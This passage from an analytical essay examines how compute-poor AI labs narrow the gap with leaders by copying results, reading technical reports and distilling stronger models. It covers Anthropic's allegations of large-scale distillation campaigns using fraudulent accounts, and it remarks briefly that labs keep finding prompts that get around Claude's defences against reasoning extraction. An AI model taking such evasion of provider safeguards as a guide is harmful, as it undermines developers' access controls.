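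Weak correlations are to be expected when the data on GPUs are so poor. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected reported how many GPUs were used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors, and could compare the published number with the author's answer for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 65 cases and fewer in 21. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs may have gone to experiments left out of the paper. Published figures therefore miss some of the experiment compute, and random errors of this kind make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

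Even with perfect data, the results might not apply to AI labs. The median paper used four GPUs, and researchers with so few choose questions they can study with them. A clever paper of that kind can collect many citations without making anyone's models better. Both studies also count the chips a project used rather than the chips the researchers had available, so they leave out projects that people never started for lack of chips.

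A stronger study would follow the same researchers before and after their access to compute changed. Shared public clusters could provide the data if they receive more good applications than they can accept, because groups that narrowly won computing time should resemble those that narrowly missed out. PhD students who move from Chinese universities to AI labs would be a weaker test, because they gain experienced colleagues, better data and unpublished methods at the same time as many more GPUs.

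## What compute-poor labs gain from other labs' experiments

Chinese labs may trail the leaders by only months because richer labs have already run many of the experiments the Chinese labs would otherwise need to run. A rival's new model shows that an idea works, a technical report may explain how, and the model's answers can be used as training data. Each of these saves experiments, but a lab that depends on them has to wait for another lab to do the work first.

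### Learning that something works

If only one research idea in 20 works, the first lab to find a good one will need about 20 tests on average. A lab that hears which idea worked can skip the failures, though it still has to work out any details the first lab kept secret. Epoch AI also expects that once one lab has made a breakthrough, others will put more effort into it because they know it is possible, as with the first four-minute mile.

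A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. They did so without seeing DeepMind's paper, which came out on the same day as their own. They knew the general design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. On proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, their model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Training it took four weeks on 64 V100s, or about 43,000 GPU-hours, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute. The training figures for both models exclude earlier experiments, so it is unclear how much research compute the academics saved.

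Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1. The time between releases is only a rough guide to how long copying takes, since the other labs may have been working on the same idea before OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. If that is true, labs with plenty of compute may be the fastest at copying.

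### Reading other labs' results

A technical report can spare other labs more experiments than a product announcement can, because it describes which choices worked. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) argues that Chinese labs spare one another much of the cost of testing ideas by publishing thorough reports and deliberately sharing knowledge. Because most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, he expects this sharing to keep the labs in business longer than outsiders think.

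Lambert doesn't estimate the saving, but Lab A and Lab B from the first section suggest an upper limit. Lab A has 900 units of experiment compute and Lab B has 90, so ten labs like Lab B would together have as much as Lab A. If they never repeated an experiment and could trust each other's results without retesting them, each would benefit from 900 units' worth of experiments.

Real labs get much less than that. They often work on the same questions at the same time, and a result from one lab may not hold with another's data and chips. Lambert says that building the best model now depends on developing hardware, data and software together, which is why Chinese labs don't all build on one shared base model. AI companies also tend to take open-source tools and keep their improved versions private. Lambert knows of no fully open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts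 models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Rich labs can read the same reports and learn from the same models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Researchers also move in both directions between rich and poor labs, and between universities and companies. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying favours compute-poor labs very much. Lambert, however, thinks closed labs gain less from open reports because they are already some months ahead.

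Even when both labs copy from each other, the poorer lab can gain far more, because the richer lab has more results to copy. If Lab A has 900 units of results, Lab B has 90, and each can use a tenth of the other's with no overlap, Lab A ends up with 909 units and Lab B with 180. The gap falls from tenfold to about fivefold. If each can use half, it falls below twofold. Epoch AI is right that a trick that makes both labs twice as efficient leaves the gap unchanged, but access to another lab's results adds more to the lab that has fewer of its own. The bigger obstacle for Lab B is that leading labs publish so little.

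Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% increase in R&D by other firms working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. Epoch doubts that an effect this size could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, but acknowledges that the measures aren't directly comparable.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, in its original, strict sense, trains a small model to match the probabilities that a large model gives to each possible next token. Outsiders usually get only the large model's finished answers and train on those, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls synthetic data.

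In November 2024, soon after o1 appeared, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of its answers and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* recounts this case, drawing on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

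DeepSeek measured how much of R1's reasoning ability smaller models can learn. It trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
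| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for US high-school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. So a lab that distills still needs a reasonably large model of its own and the compute to pretrain it.

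Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47% on AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that small models trained this way need enormous compute and may still do worse than distilled ones.

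Reinforcement learning is still useful after distillation. The Skywork-OR1 project applied it to the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and raised the model's AIME score from 72.6% to 79.7%, level with R1. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks a model typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Labs that distill other labs' models therefore still need to run some of the experiments that are hardest to do at small scale.

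Some evidence supports the worry that distilled models do best on familiar benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the 7-billion-parameter model and got 52% on AIME 2024 but only 39% on AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release. However, the Qwen model it started from also did worse on the newer test, dropping from 21% to 9%. Distillation added about 30 points on both tests, so the gain wasn't just memory of old problems. It is less clear whether the gain extends far beyond mathematics. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

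Epoch AI combined several pieces of weak evidence to estimate how much distillation reduces the compute needed across many skills. Ai2 used distillation in training Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though other parts of the recipe also contributed. Epoch also considered that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If "several" means three to five, a gap of two to three times remains. The guess is about the compute needed to reach a given capability, so distillation makes up for a small final training run as well as for missing experiments.

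### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but it alleges that Chinese labs have distilled the model without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

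Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

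The amount of text collected matters more than the number of accounts. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total would be over 30 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen. DeepSeek would have collected less than half as much as it used for that distillation, which is probably too little to explain much of its models' quality. But grades can be useful even if they contain few tokens, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

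None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had also made no public comment on similar allegations from OpenAI, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied in July that K3 came out 15 days after Fable, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time would be a world record (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). The timing makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but doesn't rule out adding some of them late in post-training, or using older Claude models earlier. China's government insisted that the country's AI sector had made its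 progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and trained Kimi on the answers. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that US accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis.

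Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit copying as well as direct training. But the copying step alone doesn't take many chips. Claude's answers are generated on chips that Anthropic pays for, and training a 32-billion-parameter model for a single pass over 130 billion tokens would take 1,000 H800s little more than a day at 25% utilization. Anthropic's argument is stronger for pretraining a good base model and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

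People disagree about how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) says a stronger model's outputs are very useful for getting a model started on reasoning, but argues that losing access to them wouldn't slow Chinese labs massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a lab may no longer need Claude or GPT. If US companies managed to block distillation, how far the independent labs lagged over the following year would be good evidence of who is right.

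### Whether followers run fewer experiments

If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction, at 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but that Z.ai, at 12.3%, does not clearly fit it. They conclude that data from three companies, with wide margins of error, can't settle the question. They also note that MiniMax is the lab Anthropic accuses of the most distillation. But Anthropic's statement doesn't date the campaign, which may have come after September 2025, when Denain and Wu's data on MiniMax ends.

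The formula from the first section gives an idea of how large the effect should be. Let S be the experiment compute that a lab saves by using other labs' results, so that the quality of its model is proportional to (E + S)^α × F^β. With total research compute T, the best share for the final run is

F/T = β/(α + β) × (1 + S/T)

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose the best share without any copying is 10%. If Lab B, with 100 units in total, could use all 900 units' worth of Lab A's experiments, it should put everything into its final run. If it could use a ninth of them, the best share would be 20%.

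If a lab that copied nothing would spend 9.6% of its research compute on final runs, as OpenAI did, then MiniMax's figure implies that copying saved it about $190 million of experiments, or 4% of what OpenAI spent outside its final runs. Z.ai would have saved about $60 million. These estimates are very rough, because they depend on the accuracy of the shares and assume that all three labs divide their compute optimally. But both companies still spend most of their research compute outside final runs, so they clearly can't get all the results they need from other labs.

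The test can't detect every kind of spillover. A published result may make a lab's own experiments more informative without replacing any of them, for instance by helping researchers choose what to test. If that doubles the value of each experiment, E becomes 2E in the formula and the best split of compute stays the same. Z.ai could therefore learn a lot from other labs and still divide its compute much as OpenAI does.

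### Catching up and leading

Copying another lab's method takes time. Epoch AI points out that even if a lab understood a new method on the day a rival released it, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. Copying takes longer if the lab also has to work out details the rival left out.

If the leaders' methods become three times as efficient each year and a follower copies all of them six months late, the follower's methods are always about 1.7 times less efficient, whereas a lab with a lower rate of progress would fall further behind each year. Lab B has a much larger disadvantage in its final run, which is a tenth the size of Lab A's. The delay would have to be about two years for outdated methods to be as great a disadvantage as the smaller run. Claim (c), that slower research is the greater loss, is therefore false for a lab that can copy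 quickly.

Leading labs can lengthen the delay by keeping methods secret or restricting access to their best models. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says all the new campaigns targeted models on general release. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Anthropic has also tried to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning, but labs keep finding new prompts that get around its defences. Withholding a model altogether is more effective, but the developer gives up the revenue from selling it widely.

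A lab that only copies can't take the lead, however short the delay. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. To overtake its rivals, a lab needs results that nobody else has, and judging from Kyutai's logs, novel work seems to take more experiments than familiar work.

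Copying can still help a lab get close enough to the leading labs that one good idea of its own would put it ahead. Epoch AI thinks few original innovations have been large enough to make up for a tenfold compute gap. Its one possible exception is reasoning models, which came from OpenAI.
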